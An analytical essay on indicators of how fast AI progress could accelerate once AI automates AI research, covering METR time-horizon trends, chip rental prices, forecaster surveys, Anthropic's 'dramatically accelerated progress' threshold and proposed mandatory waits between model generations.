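
Takeoff speed depends on how fast horizons grow, which is easier to measure than their exact length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

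Equal multiples are not always equally hard to achieve, though. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking them two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some of the earlier growth was thus less impressive than it looks. This matters less for recent models, whose horizons are well beyond 30 minutes.

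A larger doubt is whether these horizons apply to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that horizons extrapolated from index scores, at 80% reliability, were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Part of this gap may come from how well the people being timed know the code. Wiblin notes that METR's testers are new to the code they work on, and that someone who knows it well might sometimes need only a tenth of the time. A ten-hour task for METR could then be a one-hour task for OpenAI's staff. A constant 33-fold gap would also mean only a delay of about five doublings, or 20 months at the current rate. But Naam found that the gap grew between June and October, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly than the forecasts. If the gap keeps growing this way for another year, that will be good evidence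 for a gradual takeoff.

### What chip rents and hidden models could show

Outsiders can track the price of computing power without any company's permission. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd argued in spring 2026 that this price should approach the value of the work one more AI worker can do. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, then rented for about $2 an hour and could run about ten GPT-5-level workers. Todd thought the rent might approach an American office worker's wage, about $50 an hour, if AI could fully replace a remote employee.

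Computing power normally gets about 30% cheaper each year. Wiblin reported in July that H100 rents had instead risen 50% since December, even though better chips had come out. This fits a fast takeoff, but it also fits a shortage, because the number of machines that make advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year and demand for coding agents had risen sharply. Rents could rise from $2 to $3 an hour without AI doing any research, but a rise to $20 while AI revenue was growing slowly would be much harder to explain unless companies were buying chips for their own use.

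The lag between internal and public models would be at least as useful, but no company publishes it regularly. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that companies run their models with 10,000 times more computing power than the public does. Even a company that released every model immediately could therefore do more with it than its customers could. It would help if companies disclosed how their best internal and public models scored on the same day, and how much computing power they used to get each score.

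### Why one faster year is weak evidence

When Claude Mythos Preview jumped ahead of the trend in April, Todd listed several possible explanations. The jump might have been a fluke, partly because Anthropic had been behind on the index and was catching up. It might have come from a one-time increase in computing power, as Wiblin also suspected. AI might have learned general skills that help with tasks of any length, or it might have begun to speed up researchers' work. Todd thought one of the first two explanations was most likely.

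A pure fluke became less likely over the following months, but the other explanations remained possible. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replotted METR's data on Anthropic and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fits quite well. That would mean the acceleration was real but smaller than the factor of 1.9 METR reported. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration it found in 2024 may not be general, since its data mostly cover programming and mathematics.

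Anthropic's index rose about 15.5 points a year at the old pace. The table gives the points it would gain from now on in three possible futures, to show how long it could take to tell what is happening.

| Time from now | Old pace returns | Doubled pace holds | Pace is double now and doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| 6 months | 8 | 16 | 22 |
| 12 months | 16 | 31 | 67 |

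After three months, a steady doubled pace and a runaway one would differ by only about one and a half points. After six months, they would differ by about seven points, slightly less than the jump with Mythos. The difference would take most of a year to become too large for one unusual model to explain.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that the research loop is strong enough for a fast takeoff, and then AI progress runs at double its old pace for a year. They think such a year was 90% likely with a strong loop and 60% likely without one, because new training methods or extra chips could also have doubled the pace. This raises their estimate only to 50%. Suppose progress then keeps accelerating for a second year while computing power grows at its usual rate. If they consider this 70% likely with a strong loop and 10% likely without one, their estimate rises to about 88%.

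The probabilities are invented, but the second year should count for more because a single improvement in tools gives only a temporary burst. "Usual rate" has to cover the computing power for experiments as well as for training, because otherwise a company could produce the same result by moving chips from serving customers to research.

While AI is taking over research, progress can accelerate even if the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself, because each newly automated task leaves people more time for the rest. The fast and gradual predictions therefore differ clearly only once AI leads almost all of the work. The pace should then keep rising if the loop is strong, and level off or fall if it is weak. The most informative chart would plot the pace of progress against the share of research AI leads. At Anthropic that share is 26%, a level at which the pace should rise under either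 view.

### Which results would change forecasters' minds

An indicator is most useful if people who disagree about takeoff say in advance how a result would change their forecasts. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this with eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes the pilot, in which the organizers asked participants how likely AI progress was to more than triple in speed if AI matched top human researchers by 2027.

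The exact question was whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 through 2023. Before considering any particular test result, the median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

When forecasters assumed that AI did better than people at open-ended research projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5% and 18%. Nearly all the change came from the superforecasters, and it removed most of the disagreement. Neither group thought it would learn much if AI beat people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, because many already expected that to happen by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the pilot thought a threefold speed-up was more likely than not, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical.

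The forecasters disagreed far more about what would follow. The pilot asked about extreme events such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The superforecasters' medians were below 0.5% for all of these events, and the experts' were above 18%. The gap remained even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration. Better measurements of AI research could therefore settle much of the argument about speed while doing little to resolve the one about consequences.

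A sample of eighteen people is too small to support strong conclusions about forecasters in general, and on several questions their answers differed by orders of magnitude. The threefold figure is also hard to apply now because of its baseline. Progress on the Epoch index was already two to three times as fast after September 2024 as before, so METR's doubling at Anthropic starts from a higher baseline than the pilot's. On the pilot's definition, the speed-up would have to start almost immediately, because a two-year period that ends before 2029 must begin by January 2027.

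### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has attached one of these indicators to its own safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises it, the company meets the threshold when two things are true:

1. It observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
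2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

The early evidence was poor. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed because of other evidence, including its own evaluations, but found that the report did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one and had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR asked for measures that would give earlier warning.

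In August, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic's next risk report said AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that document, notes that the company's best tests based on research tasks no longer distinguished between its models. Anthropic was therefore judging whether it had crossed the threshold just as some of its best tests stopped being informative.

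METR reviewed the August report with access to a private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. That week Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic already had. On 10 November, Anthropic said in its amended share-offering document that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace and the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

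The definition is loose enough that people could reach different verdicts from the same data. METR's 95% interval for the acceleration of Anthropic's index runs from 1.5 to 2.8, with the threshold, a doubling, near the middle. On METR's central estimates, AI alone has raised the pace to only about 1.8 times the old rate. Whether that meets the definition depends on whether AI has to account for the whole doubling or only most of it.

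Anthropic's August comparison also used a different baseline from the one in its policy. It compared the pace of research with what that pace would have been without AI, whereas the policy uses an earlier pace. If research has become harder, progress without AI would now be slower than it used to be, so twice that pace would be easier to reach than twice the earlier one.

The word "expects" is probably the most useful part of the definition, because it lets a company act on a forecast. Observing a sustained doubling takes about a year of data, and a fast takeoff could be well advanced by then. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and the company that bears the consequences of the forecast also decides when to make it.

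### What a reading could trigger

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed rules for all frontier companies. The rules would make risk assessments and outside testing mandatory, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

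A fixed wait would hardly matter in a gradual takeoff, when a company might need a year to build each much stronger model anyway. In a fast one, it would stop the time between generations from shrinking towards zero, and Ord showed that growth can't head towards infinity at a fixed date unless that time does shrink towards zero. Even if building each model took no time, a company could go through the loop at most about six times a year with a 60-day wait, or four times with a 90-day wait. It could still make faster progress by taking larger steps, or by using its older models during the wait.

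Wiblin's notes list a broader statement, signed by more than 1,350 employees of frontier AI companies, calling for an international effort to develop ways to manage the speed of AI development. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments could use data on automation to decide what companies must report, or whether to require a minimum level of human involvement in research.

Rules like these need a definition of "much stronger" that companies can't easily get around. If it meant eight points on a capabilities index, about the size of the Mythos jump, a company could train a series of models that each gained seven. A law could instead count the total gain since the last wait. At 29 points a year, roughly Anthropic's recent pace, an eight-point limit would require a new wait after about every three months of progress. But someone outside the company would have to test internal models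 as well as public ones, and replace the tests as models reached the top scores.
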